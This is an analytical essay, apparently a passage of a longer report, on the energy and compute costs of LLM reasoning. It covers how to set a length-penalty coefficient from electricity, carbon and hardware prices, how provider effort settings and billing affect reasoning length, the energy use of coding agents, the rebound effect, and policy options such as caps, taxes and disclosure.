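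A short extra training run needs far fewer answers to offset the energy it uses. A practice attempt takes about as much energy as an ordinary answer of the same length. If each shortened answer saves 40% of that energy, and writing attempts again accounts for 87% of the training energy, about three shortened answers offset each attempt. Arora and Zanette's training used 3,200 problems. At an assumed eight attempts per problem, about 74,000 shortened answers would offset a run of that size.

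Experiments to find a good λ could take much more compute than the final run. Reinforcement learning across the Olmo 3 family took about 12 times as many chip-hours in total as the final runs alone. If tuning λ took that much experimentation, the 92 million answers would become about 1.1 billion.

Developers can also reduce training energy directly. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) describes a controller at Nvidia that lowers the chips' clock speeds, with separate settings for when the model generates attempts and when its parameters are updated. It cut the chips' energy per training token by up to 16.9% with a small loss of speed. The controller optimizes for energy without changing the model's reward.

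Adding an energy or compute penalty to a training run that would happen anyway may use no extra energy for later savings to offset. If the penalty made the practice attempts 20% shorter on average and their energy use fell in proportion, the larger Olmo 3 run would have used about 17,000 kWh less.

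## Price calculations: how large the cost term should be

If a right answer earns a reward of 1, and the cost coefficient λ is to stand for a real price, it has to be

λ = price of a thousand tokens ÷ value of a right answer

If tokens cost one cent per thousand and a right answer is worth $1, λ is 0.01, the value used in the stopping example above. Researchers who train models with length penalties choose λ differently, and their values are far higher than electricity prices would justify.

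### How researchers choose λ

Most researchers adjust the size of the cost term to trade accuracy against length, as Arora and Zanette did. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* finds that the best size differs between training methods and between models, whereas a price for energy and compute would not depend on the training method.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) uses a strength of 0.33. At 1.0, responses became much shorter but the model gained little from training. As the strength fell, responses grew longer, and performance improved until it levelled off near 0.33.

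*SmartThinker* (2026) recalculates its coefficient from the answers the model gives during training. The aim is that training never discourages a right answer just for being long, which limits the coefficient to

share of wrong answers ÷ (average length reward − lowest length reward)

If a quarter of the answers are wrong, the average length reward is −0.3 and the lowest is −1, the limit is 0.36. If the model improves so that only an eighth are wrong, and nothing else changes, the limit halves to 0.18, and the penalty per token halves with it.

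These choices make sense for researchers who want short, accurate answers, but they imply strange prices. One setting in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length* deducts up to 0.0001 per token, or $100 per million tokens if a right answer is worth $1. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* page lists its most expensive model, Claude Fable 5.2, at $40 per million output tokens. The maximum penalty would match that price if a right answer were worth 40 cents.

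### Electricity and climate damage

Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a long answer, with a median of 5,000 output tokens, uses 3.91 Wh, or about 0.78 Wh per thousand tokens. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, assume an electricity price of $0.15 per kWh. At that price, the electricity for the whole answer costs $0.0006, or $0.00012 per thousand tokens. At $0.10 per kWh, it would cost $0.0004 for the whole answer.

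That price may leave out the harm that emissions do to other people. A Pigouvian charge adds the estimated harm to the price, so that whoever causes it pays for it. Suppose each kWh releases 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide and each tonne does $200 of damage. Generating the answer releases about 1.6 grams, so the charge is about $0.0003. This brings the total to $0.0009, or $0.00018 per thousand tokens. The charge would have to be smaller if the electricity price already included a carbon tax.

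In the stopping example, reasoning continues until another thousand tokens would raise the chance of a right answer by less than the penalty set by λ. If the answer is worth $1, the electricity price alone stops reasoning after 12,000 tokens. Adding the carbon charge lowers this to 11,000. An energy estimate ten times as high would lower it to 8,000, so the uncertainty in the 3.91 Wh figure matters less than it might seem.

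### The full price of compute

An answer also takes up time on expensive chips. Feng and Stiller estimate that an hour of a busy chip costs $2.40, excluding electricity. They start from a $285,000 server with eight chips, add networking and storage, and spread the total over five years with interest. They then add maintenance and data-centre space, and assume the chips are busy 70% of the time.

In Oviedo and colleagues' typical set-up, each chip accounts for about 1.07 kW, including its share of the server and the cooling. An answer that uses 3.91 Wh therefore takes about 13 seconds of one chip's time, which costs $0.0088. Electricity makes up only about 6% of the combined cost of chip time and electricity.

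Yang and Armour make a similar comparison for smaller machines. Matching the output of one RTX PRO 6000 card takes $24,000 to $34,000 of hardware, depending on the type, and $500 to $1,700 of electricity a year at $0.20 per kWh. Over five years of use, the electricity costs $2,500 to $8,500, so the hardware costs about 3 to 14 times as much. They used second-hand prices and left out cooling and the rest of the computer.

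The last two rows of the table use Anthropic's current list prices.

| What the price covers | Per thousand tokens | Per 5,000-token answer | Reasoning stops after | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.00012 | $0.0006 | 12,000 tokens | 90.0% |
| Electricity and carbon | $0.00018 | $0.0009 | 11,000 tokens | 90.0% |
| Electricity, carbon and hardware | $0.0019 | $0.0097 | 8,000 tokens | 89.8% |
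| List price, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.01 | $0.05 | 5,000 tokens | 88.4% |
| List price, Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.04 | $0.20 | 3,000 tokens | 83.8% |

Including hardware in the cost term shortens the reasoning more than including electricity and carbon does, and using list prices shortens it most. But a list price is a poor measure of what another thousand tokens costs society. It presumably also covers research, training and staff, which cost no more when an answer gets longer. Any profit in the price grows with the length of the answer, but it is a payment from the customer to the provider and uses no resources. Anthropic's page for *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the previous version's price as $50 per million output tokens. A penalty tied to the list price would have fallen by 20%, to $40, with the new version, even if each token used as much electricity as before.

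List prices also don't rise in step with the energy estimate. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens, GPT-6 Sol at $10 and GPT-6 Luna at $0.50. At Luna's price, 5,000 tokens cost $0.0025, well below the $0.0097 calculated above. Luna probably uses much less energy and chip time than the large models assumed in that calculation.

If a provider already counts its hardware and electricity costs, adding the carbon charge would raise its λ by only about 3%, and the stopping point in this example would stay at 8,000 tokens. Carbon damage would have to be about $5,600 a tonne to match the effect of the hardware.

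### What could change the result

The value of a right answer affects λ as much as the price does. If a right answer is worth one cent instead of $1, λ is a hundred times as large, and reasoning stops after 5,000 tokens when the price covers only electricity, or after 1,000 when it also covers hardware and carbon. A cost term based on the actual price of energy could therefore shorten reasoning on questions where a right answer is worth very little to the user.

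The best length for a reasoning trace also depends on how accuracy grows with length. In the L1 experiments, each doubling of length added the same number of points to the model's accuracy. If each doubling adds five points and a right answer is worth $1, the best length is about 600,000 tokens at the electricity price, 37,000 with hardware and carbon included, and 7,200 at Sonnet's list price. On this curve, even charging for electricity, hardware and carbon together would not shorten a typical trace. The L1 measurements stopped at 3,600 tokens, so all three lengths are extrapolations, but they suggest that only list prices would reliably cut reasoning that still helps.

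In theory, any penalty above zero removes reasoning that the model can identify as useless, but a tiny penalty may have little effect in training. If the penalty is set at the electricity price, the reward for a right answer of 2,000 tokens is only 0.0005 higher than for one of 6,000, while the reward for a right answer is about 1 higher than for a wrong one. When the model's attempts at a question include both right and wrong answers, the difference in length hardly affects what the model learns.

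However, on questions that the model always gets right, ordinary GRPO cancels out the size of the penalty, so even a tiny penalty pushes the model strongly toward brevity. A developer who trained with an accurate energy price might therefore see reasoning shrink considerably, but mostly because of the algorithm rather than the price.

### Costs missing from the electricity bill

One reply is that the bill understates the harm. A large data centre may force a utility to build power lines and plants that other customers help pay for. It may draw cooling water from a place where water is scarce but cheap. If chips or grid connections are in short supply, each long answer also takes capacity from someone else.

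These costs could be serious for the people affected, but they would have to be very large to change λ much. To match the effect of the hardware, they would have to be about $2.20 per kWh, nearly 15 times the electricity price. The assumed carbon damage is $0.08 per kWh.

A charge per token is also an imprecise way to recover the cost of new power lines, which depends mainly on how much power the data centre may draw at its busiest. A connection fee would reflect that maximum directly, whereas a charge per token would be the same at three in the morning as on a hot afternoon when the grid is close to its limit.

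### The price that a fixed budget creates

A fixed energy budget gives energy what economists call a shadow price, even if nobody charges for it. The shadow price is the value of what one more unit of a limited resource would make possible.

Suppose a service answers a million questions a day, each worth $1 and each following the curve in the stopping example. With energy priced at the electricity rate, each answer runs to 12,000 tokens, and the service uses about 9,400 kWh a day. If its supply is limited to half that, it can use only 6,000 tokens per answer. Another thousand tokens would raise the chance of a right answer by 0.39 percentage points, worth $0.0039, and use 0.78 Wh, so extra electricity would be worth about $5 per kWh. The last thousand tokens within the limit are worth about $10 per kWh. Any energy price between $5 and $10 per kWh would lead the model to stop at 6,000 tokens,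 so the shadow price is 33 to 67 times the price on the bill.

Real questions differ in how much they benefit from longer reasoning, so a shared price works better than a fixed length limit. With the same λ for every question, the model uses energy where it adds the most value. A uniform limit would cut off reasoning on hard questions while it was still improving the answer substantially, and would allow more reasoning than easy questions need.

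An operator can adjust λ while the system runs, as the GAR router does to keep within its carbon limit, instead of calculating the shadow price in advance. The resulting λ reflects how tight the budget is, not how much damage the electricity does. If the system would stay within the budget anyway, the shadow price is zero.

The cost of energy also varies by place and hour. When demand is high, grid operators use plants that cost more to run, and when power lines are full, cheap electricity in one region can't reach another. The carbon released per kWh also depends on which plants are running. If a shortage raised the price of electricity from $0.15 to $3 per kWh, the best length in the stopping example would fall from 12,000 tokens to 7,000.

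Hardware costs vary in a similar way. When every chip is busy, a longer answer delays or displaces other work, but when some are idle, using one for another 13 seconds costs little beyond the electricity. OpenAI charges 30% less for eligible background requests if the customer will wait up to two hours, and 40% less if they will wait up to eight, presumably because it can run them when it has spare capacity.

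A model can't follow such changes if training has fixed its λ. A developer could train it to accept a price or a budget in the prompt. Otherwise the operator has to apply the price through something adjustable from hour to hour, such as a router or a stopping rule.

### Who faces the price

The company that runs the model pays for the chips and electricity. A developer who builds a product on the model usually pays by the token, and a subscriber pays a flat fee. Each has a different reason to want more or less reasoning.

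A developer using Fable 5.2 pays $0.04 per thousand tokens, more than 200 times the estimated price of the electricity and carbon. A developer who watches that bill already has a strong reason to shorten the reasoning, and an energy charge is unlikely to influence one who ignores it. But the provider, not the developer, trains the model, and it earns money from every token it sells above cost.

Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, show how this can lead to too much reasoning. In their example, a user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02, and providers charge 25% more than their costs. The better provider can offer two levels of reasoning:

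| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Value to the user | $1.40 | $1.80 |
| Provider's cost | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 |
| Provider's profit | $0.06 | $0.25 |
| Value minus cost | $1.15 | $0.80 |

The longer reasoning costs an extra $0.75 and adds $0.40 of value, but it quadruples the provider's profit. The user buys it because the only rival offers a worse deal at either of its levels. A rival with a more competitive offer would limit the provider's ability to do this. In experiments with open models, including some distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the market was up to 19% less efficient than it could have been.

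The proposed remedy is an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected quality. The user pays the winner according to how much more value it provides than the runner-up. In the example, the rival could offer the user at most $0.50 of value without making a loss. The better provider could then charge $0.90 for short reasoning and make a $0.65 profit, or charge $1.30 for long reasoning and make $0.30, so it would choose short reasoning. The scheme requires someone to measure quality reliably, which is much easier for mathematics than for advice or writing.

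The market already puts some pressure on providers to make their models use fewer tokens. Anthropic's page quotes a customer who found that Claude Opus 5.5 at its lowest effort setting beat the previous Opus at high effort, with about 60% fewer output tokens. Anthropic chose which customer to quote, but that choice suggests that customers compare total bills as well as prices per token.

### Tokens the customer can't see

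Comparing bills is harder when most of the tokens are hidden. Google describes its output price as "including thinking tokens". *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes a request that used 2,624 tokens for reasoning and 326 for the answer, so the customer could not see 89% of the output tokens on the bill.

A dishonest provider could exploit this by inventing tokens or by generating unnecessary ones. Both raise the bill, but invented tokens use almost no energy. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find in *Token Inflation* that providers could greatly overstate the amount of hidden reasoning without detection. *CoIn* (2025) considers a provider that pads the trace with random or repeated text, and proposes having a trusted third party check the token count.

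Providers can overcharge even for visible text, because the same words can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that charging by the character would remove the incentive to misreport the split. That wouldn't help with a hidden trace, because the customer can't count its characters either.

Unnecessary reasoning does use electricity. Some services generate several answers and return the most common one. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) examines a provider that keeps generating answers after an honest provider would have stopped, and charges the user for the extras. Reasoning models make this more expensive for the user, because each extra answer can include its own long trace. These papers show what a provider could do, not that any company does it. They also show that a bill for hidden tokens is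 weak evidence of how much energy an answer used.

### Flat fees

A subscriber on a flat fee pays nothing extra for a longer trace, so they have no financial reason to ask for a shorter one. The provider's incentive also reverses, because more reasoning now adds to its costs but not to its income.

Feng and Stiller compared running costs with per-token prices on 106 programming tasks. In one set-up, Qwen3.8-27B with thinking off made either one or eight attempts at each task, and the service returned the first attempt that passed a set of screening tests. Going from one attempt to eight roughly doubled the running costs, from $18.67 to $37.15 per thousand requests. At catalogue prices, the per-token bill would have risen almost sevenfold, from $14.27 to $98.55.

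They then modelled a company that sells access to the model and gives half its revenue to a cloud provider, which pays the running costs. With token billing, the cloud provider loses money if the model makes one attempt and profits if it makes eight. With a flat price of $57.77 per thousand requests, the reverse is true. Token billing therefore leads to eight attempts and a flat price leads to one, although the average price is about the same. This result holds only if the cloud provider receives between roughly 39% and 60% of the revenue.

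The better choice depends on the user. Eight attempts produced 19 more right answers than one, and 8 more wrong ones. If errors and waiting did no harm, the extra attempts would be worthwhile if a right answer was worth more than about ten cents. But they also delayed delivery by about half an hour. If right answers are worth $1 each, a single attempt is better when an hour of waiting costs the user more than about 30 cents. The experiment varied the number of attempts, not the length of one trace. But long traces also keep people waiting, and for many users that delay probably matters far more than the electricity.

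Some subscriptions are moving away from flat charges. OpenAI now publishes per-token rates for ChatGPT that replace its per-message rates. Under the old rates, a message with a long reasoning trace cost the same as one with a short trace on the same model. Under the new rates, asking for more reasoning can raise the total charge, though the price per token stays the same.

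## Deployed services: effort settings and total electricity use

Users of the large commercial services can ask for more or less reasoning, but the model mostly sets the length itself for each question, which is roughly what a cost term should make it do. AI's total electricity use is still growing quickly, because it also depends on how many answers people want and how much work goes into each one.

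### How current models limit reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let developers choose a named level of reasoning. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", Anthropic's *Effort* lists five from "low" to "max", and Google's *Gemini thinking* lists up to four from "minimal" to "high". Within each level, the models use fewer tokens on simple requests and more on complex ones. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude may answer a simple factual question without thinking, and that no level guarantees thinking on every request.

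Anthropic calls its effort setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and warns that the same level produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5. Developers had more exact control on Gemini models before version 3, where they could set a thinking budget, which Google Cloud describes as an upper limit on thinking tokens. Google and Anthropic have both since deprecated such budgets, according to *Reasoning*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. Without a token budget, nobody can convert an effort level into joules before measuring how much the model writes.

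The only firm limit left is a cap on output tokens. Google's cap doesn't change how much the model thinks, so, like OpenAI's, it can cut a response off before the answer. Anthropic's cap applies to each request separately. An agent may make dozens of requests for one task, so the cap doesn't limit the task's total tokens.

Prompting a model to reason less doesn't always work either. In Anthropic's tests, telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating didn't stop it from thinking when effort was set to medium or higher. Developers can't switch reasoning off completely in Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a low effort setting reduces it.

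In agents, the effort setting affects more than thinking. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that at higher effort Claude reads more files, checks more of its work and goes further before consulting the user. Lower effort also means fewer tool calls. The setting therefore controls some work that a penalty on reasoning tokens does not cover.

These guides explain how to use finished models, and customers can't tell from the settings whether training included a cost term. A model could learn to be brief on easy questions from a length penalty, from budgets in its training prompts or from short examples. Moonshot AI and Naver have described using length rewards in commercial models.

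### Routers and allowances in ChatGPT

With GPT-5.5, OpenAI used a router to determine whether a question sent to ChatGPT's fast mode, Instant, needed its reasoning mode, Thinking. Workplace administrators could send the router's reasoning requests to a smaller model, according to OpenAI's guide for enterprise customers. But many users found the router opaque, and it didn't always pick the most capable model, The Decoder reported when OpenAI moved automatic switching into a settings menu.

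Most individuals who pay for ChatGPT now choose the thinking level themselves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Plus and Pro subscribers set it by hand on the web, while Business customers still have an automatic option. Free users get a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with a "Think" option for harder questions.

For subscribers on a flat fee, allowances limit each person's use of the most expensive models, partly as a price would. A subscriber who reaches a Thinking limit may continue with another model. On the $200 Pro plan, using up the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro switches the subscriber to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort. Total use can still grow with the number of subscribers.

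### A ceiling or a dial

In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) tested what an effort setting changes by giving 448 problems to OpenAI's two open reasoning models (20 and 120 billion parameters) at low, medium and high effort. The problems came from psychology experiments and covered arithmetic in digits and in words, syllogisms, logical consistency, relations between objects, and judgements about causes.

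The models wrote almost the same number of tokens on arithmetic at every effort level. The setting changed the token count more on two of the tasks that needed longer traces, but far less than the choice of task did. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit, and that the models' habits, fixed in training, determine how much they reason about each problem.

The problems were too easy to show whether effort settings have an effect. A limit that a model never reaches can't shorten its output, and a perfect stopping rule would also produce the same trace at every effort level if more reasoning couldn't change the answer. Effort does have an effect on harder or more varied prompts. In the AI Energy Score tests, the larger of these two models used 60% more energy at high effort than at low. Anthropic describes Claude as thinking less about the same difficult problem at lower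 effort.

UK AISI says that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, in Hu and Wang's terms, treat the effort setting as a ceiling on reasoning. On prompts that seem easy, the models may produce no reasoning tokens even at high effort. Turning the setting down would therefore save little electricity on easy questions and the most on hard ones, where the lost reasoning is most likely to matter.

### Defaults and the trend in output length

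When a developer doesn't choose a level, the company's default applies. UK AISI lists very different ones:

| Default | Examples |
|---|---|
| Off | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
| Medium | GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| High | Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Max | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 |

The same effort setting name can mean different amounts of reasoning at different companies, but changing the default within one company can matter a lot. Anthropic's default was high for Claude Opus 5 and is medium for Opus 5.5, so requests that don't specify a setting now run one level lower. Few people may choose a lower setting themselves. TheWinCentral, a small technology site, reported that fewer than 1% of paying ChatGPT subscribers used a light thinking mode that OpenAI has since removed.

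Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same work. OpenAI reports in *Using GPT-6* that GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models in several evaluations with substantially fewer output tokens, and that each task cost less despite a higher price per token. APIYI, which resells access to AI models, puts the reduction in tokens at about 70% compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.5 times the price per token. By those figures, each task costs 25% less. If energy per token rose as much as the price did, energy per task would also fall by only 25%.

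These comparisons come from evaluations that OpenAI chose to report. They hold the task fixed, but customers may be setting longer tasks, so the comparisons don't show whether the average response is getting shorter.

### What people ask for

Many everyday requests don't need a reasoning model at all. Zhang and Long (2026), in *The Electricity Cost of Everyday AI*, sorted 10,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot use, by the least powerful tool that seemed sufficient:

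| Least powerful tool that seemed sufficient | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| No language model (search, a calculator or other software) | 6.4% |
| Small language model | 35.4% |
| Reasoning model | 5.3% |
| Agent that uses tools | 1.5% |
| Ordinary large model, or not comparable | 51.4% |

They estimate that matching each task to the right tool would save 10% of the energy if people now used an ordinary large model for everything, and 76% if they used a reasoning model for everything. These figures imply that the reasoning model uses 3.75 times as much energy as the ordinary model on this mix of tasks (0.90 ÷ 0.24), close to the average increase of 3.7 times that Yang and Armour measured when they turned thinking on.

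The shares are provisional. Zhang and Long's paper is a draft, and they describe the labels as a first pass. They haven't yet checked the labels against human judgement or tested whether the simpler tools would have given good answers. People who use WildChat may also differ from other users. Zhang and Long also describe an experiment in which people chose less powerful tools after seeing energy comparisons, but in places they call its results "expected", so it isn't yet evidence that such comparisons change people's choices.

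The 76% saving also applies only if the reasoning model reasons at length about every request. A model that skips reasoning on simple requests already achieves part of that saving. An energy or compute penalty in training could save more, but it couldn't send requests to a calculator or a smaller model, as a router does.

### Agents

The 1.5% of conversations that seemed to need an agent could use more electricity than all the others combined. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026), Simon Couch, a heavy user of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, estimated its electricity use from the token counts in real session logs. One session can involve hundreds of requests, each longer than a typical query, and the median session used about 41 Wh. If 1.5% of tasks used that much and the rest used 0.31 Wh each, agents would account for two thirds of the electricity.

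Hunner (2026) calculates that Couch's use came to about 1,300 Wh a day, or 3.7% of an average American's share of national electricity generation. Willison (2026) puts the price of the tokens at $15 to $20 a day. At $0.15 per kWh, the electricity would cost about 20 cents a day, roughly 1% of the token price.

In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (August 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his Claude Code logs, in which 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and used 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that this took 170 kWh in total, with a range of 70 to 330, or about 150 Wh per prompt. The median session used 0.6 kWh, about 15 times Couch's, mainly because his sessions were much longer and often involved several agents at once.

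Only about 0.4% of those tokens were output. Some 96% were earlier text that the model reread at each step. Applying the rates that Bahi cites gives a similar total of 190 kWh:

| Type of token | Millions of tokens | Wh per million | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 13 | 1,950 | 25 kWh |
| New input | 115 | 390 | 45 kWh |
| Reread from the cache | 3,072 | 39 | 120 kWh |

If a length penalty halved the output and changed nothing else, it would save less than 7% of this energy. Taking fewer steps would save much more. Suppose each step adds 5,000 tokens to the record that the model rereads. Cutting the number of steps from 20 to 10 would reduce the tokens reread from 950,000 to 225,000, or by 76%. For an agent, a cost term should therefore count steps and rereading as well as output.

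Some users want an answer badly enough to pay for a very large number of steps. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, which is about 880,000 agent-hours.

If we assume for illustration that each agent kept a tenth of a chip busy, the run took 88,000 chip-hours. At the earlier estimates of 1.07 kW per chip and $2.40 per chip-hour, it would have used about 94 MWh and cost $14,000 for electricity and $211,000 for hardware. A cost term set at those prices would not have stopped a company that valued the result at least as much as the prize. A penalty on the length of each trace would have had even less effect, because the run was large mainly due to the number of agents.

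### Totals

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State at peak demand, according to Ostrovsky's guide for Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). A constant draw of 30 GW would use about 263 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Wiesner and colleagues cite a figure of about 205 TWh for all the world's data centres in 2018.

AI still accounts for a few percent of American electricity use, less than air conditioning or lighting. Data centres of all kinds produce less than 1% of global carbon dioxide emissions, according to a 2025 International Energy Agency report that Ostrovsky cites. But the power data centres require has roughly doubled each year. If the trend continues, American AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030, compared with the 120 GW that all of American industry averaged in 2025.

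Efficiency has also improved greatly during this growth. Google reports that the energy for a median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold in one year, to the 0.24 Wh discussed earlier. The total energy for these prompts would still rise if their number grew more than 33-fold. The median also doesn't reflect the heaviest use. If one prompt in a hundred took 150 Wh, as Hausfather's did, and the rest took 0.24 Wh, the average would be 1.74 Wh, about seven times the median. A company could report a falling median while its average and total rose. Training and experiments use additional electricity.

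### The rebound argument

Wiesner and colleagues argue that efficiency can't reduce total electricity use, because reasoning AI will use whatever electricity it saves. They note that efficiency seemed to be enough from 2010 to 2018, when data centres' computation grew by 550% but their electricity use rose by only 6%, so energy per unit of computation fell by 84%. Hardware and software improved quickly, and demand for each new service, such as search or streaming video, eventually levelled off because people have limited time to use it.

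They think both conditions are ending. Chips are approaching physical limits, and the best data centres already use only about 10% extra electricity for cooling and other overheads. Demand for reasoning has no obvious limit. Earlier language models improved by learning from human text, which is finite, but reasoning models can generate their own practice material and use more computation on each question to search further and check more. As long as the extra computation improves the results, operators have a use for spare capacity.

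A saving then gives people a reason to compute more. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed this with coal in 1865, when more efficient steam engines made coal worth using for more purposes and total consumption rose. Wiesner and colleagues expect that even if hardware became 10 times as efficient and software 1,000 times as efficient, deeper reasoning and larger deployments would keep energy use from falling. They cite companies planning gigawatts of new capacity as early evidence.

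If they are right, a cost term that shortens each answer would leave total electricity use unchanged or raise it. Their own suggestion to include environmental costs in rewards would have the same weakness unless something else limited total use.

The historical record is weaker evidence than it looks that efficiency gains caused computation to grow. Computation grew while efficiency improved, but it might have grown almost as much without the improvement, in which case efficiency saved a great deal of electricity. Hausfather similarly argues that if a 150-fold gain in chip efficiency since 2016 were going to reduce AI's energy use, it would have done so by now. That shows the gains didn't outpace the growth in computation, but showing that they caused it would require knowing how much computation people would have used at the old efficiency.

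### Reinvestment in deeper reasoning

Part of the argument is about the length of each trace, and the stopping rule can test it. Suppose better chips halve the energy per token, and λ follows the price of energy. Longer reasoning is now worthwhile, but how much longer depends on how accuracy grows with length:

| How accuracy grows | Change in best length | Change in energy per answer |
|---|---|---|
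| Each thousand tokens adds half as much as the last | 12,000 to 13,000 tokens | −46% |
| The remaining gain is inversely proportional to length | +41% | −29% |
| Each doubling of length adds the same number of points | +100% | none |

In the last case, which matches the L1 measurements, the model uses the whole saving for deeper reasoning, as Wiesner and colleagues predict. In the first, it uses very little of the saving this way. Accuracy can't keep rising by the same amount with every doubling, and Anthropic's advice for Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that returns do diminish. The company says that most of the gain is already present at high effort and that the maximum setting often adds little. Users can still move on to harder questions, where longer reasoning helps more.

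A length penalty with a fixed λ prevents this kind of reinvestment, because the penalty per token doesn't fall when chips improve, but it doesn't limit the number of answers.

### More answers

Whether people ask for enough extra answers to cancel a saving depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. With an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles use. If the energy per answer halves and the price falls with it, total energy changes by a factor of

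2^(elasticity − 1)

| Elasticity | Number of answers | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | −50% |
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 1 | +100% | unchanged |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% |
| 2 | +300% | +100% |

Total energy therefore falls only if elasticity is below 1. The rebound argument holds if elasticity is 1 or more over the relevant range of prices, even if demand has a saturation point.

The calculation assumes that the provider passes on the whole saving. If energy per answer halves but the price falls by only 20%, total energy rises only if elasticity exceeds 3.1. For a subscriber on a flat fee, the price doesn't fall, though faster answers and larger allowances might still encourage more use.

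A length penalty is much more exposed to the rebound effect than a measure that saves only electricity, because it also saves chip time. Electricity is only about 6% of the combined cost of chips and electricity, so a chip that used half the electricity but cost the same and ran no faster would lower the cost of an answer by about 3%. Even with an elasticity of 2, people would ask for only 6% more answers, and total energy would fall by 47%. Shortening a trace by half also frees half of the chip time, so the whole cost can fall by half and, at the same elasticity, total energy can double.

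Growth in use alone isn't enough to estimate the price elasticity of demand. Ostrovsky reports that ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026, while the price of a given level of capability fell rapidly. But the models also improved and more people heard about them, so we don't know how much of the increase came from lower prices. A provider could measure the response by changing prices or allowances for a random group of customers and comparing their use with that of other customers. This experiment would still miss new products that developers build only after prices have stayed low for some time.

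### When chips and power are scarce

In the short run, elasticity may hardly matter, because providers can't add capacity quickly. Ostrovsky describes grid connections as a bottleneck for companies building AI data centres. A provider with more demand than its chips can serve runs them at full capacity. If each answer becomes half as long, the same chips can produce twice as many answers while using about the same power. A cost term would not reduce electricity use in these conditions, but the rebound effect couldn't raise it much either.

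The extra answers might mean shorter queues, larger allowances for subscribers or lower prices. The provider could also use the spare chips to train new models. Any of these could be a good reason to shorten reasoning, even though none of them saves power.

Elasticity matters again over a longer period, when providers can decide how many chips to buy. Suppose each chip produces twice as many answers and the price adjusts until customers buy them all. With an elasticity of 2, the price falls by 29% and revenue per chip rises by 41%, which encourages the provider to buy more chips. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price falls by 75% and revenue per chip halves, so the provider has less reason to expand. Scarcity delays the effect on electricity use, but the dividing line is still an elasticity of 1.

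The delay may be short, because companies that can't get a grid connection have built their own gas-fired generation. Elon Musk's xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into service in 122 days. Ostrovsky expects electricity supply in the United States to keep up with demand, because power costs so much less than chips that anyone who can afford the chips can probably afford the power.

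### Caps, taxes and disclosure

A cost term acts on how a model behaves, whereas governments can act on the energy supply, its price or what companies have to publish. These measures leave different things free to grow:

| Measure | What it controls directly | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Cost term in training | Reasoning per answer | Answers, agents, uncounted tools, training |
| Cap on energy | Total energy of everyone it covers | Use by anyone it doesn't cover |
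| Tax on energy or emissions | Price per kWh or per tonne | Any use worth the higher price |
| Disclosure rule | What companies publish | All use |

Wiesner and colleagues favour caps and taxes because both can limit the rebound effect. A cap could restrict the energy available to data centres, or give people and institutions compute budgets. If everyone obeys it, total use can't exceed the limit, however elastic demand is. It is hard to choose the limit and to cover enough of the industry, since a company could move its computing to a country without a cap.

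Under a cap on total energy, the energy saved by shorter reasoning can go to more answers without pushing the total above the cap. A cost term would then help people get more from each kilowatt-hour.

A tax lets each user decide what is worth paying for, but its effect on total energy use could be small. With an elasticity of 1, the carbon charge calculated earlier would reduce the number of long answers by only about 3%. Wiesner and colleagues specify that the taxes must be "sufficiently high", and halving the number of long answers would take a charge of about $2.40 per kWh, which is 30 times the estimated climate damage.

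A carbon tax can also reduce emissions without reducing electricity use, by making cleaner power relatively cheaper. Hausfather calculates that running the same Claude Code sessions on largely clean electricity would cut their emissions by about 90%. No plausible reduction in output tokens would cut their emissions as much. A length penalty can't encourage the switch to cleaner power, because it depends only on the number of tokens.

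Disclosure rules don't limit energy use by themselves, but caps and taxes depend on reliable data about it. Hausfather notes that Anthropic has published no energy figures per prompt or per token, so estimates for Claude Code depend on rates taken from other sources. A rule that required companies to report only the energy of a median prompt would miss agents, training and growth in use. Total electricity use, reported with the number of tokens generated, would show whether consumption fell as answers got shorter.

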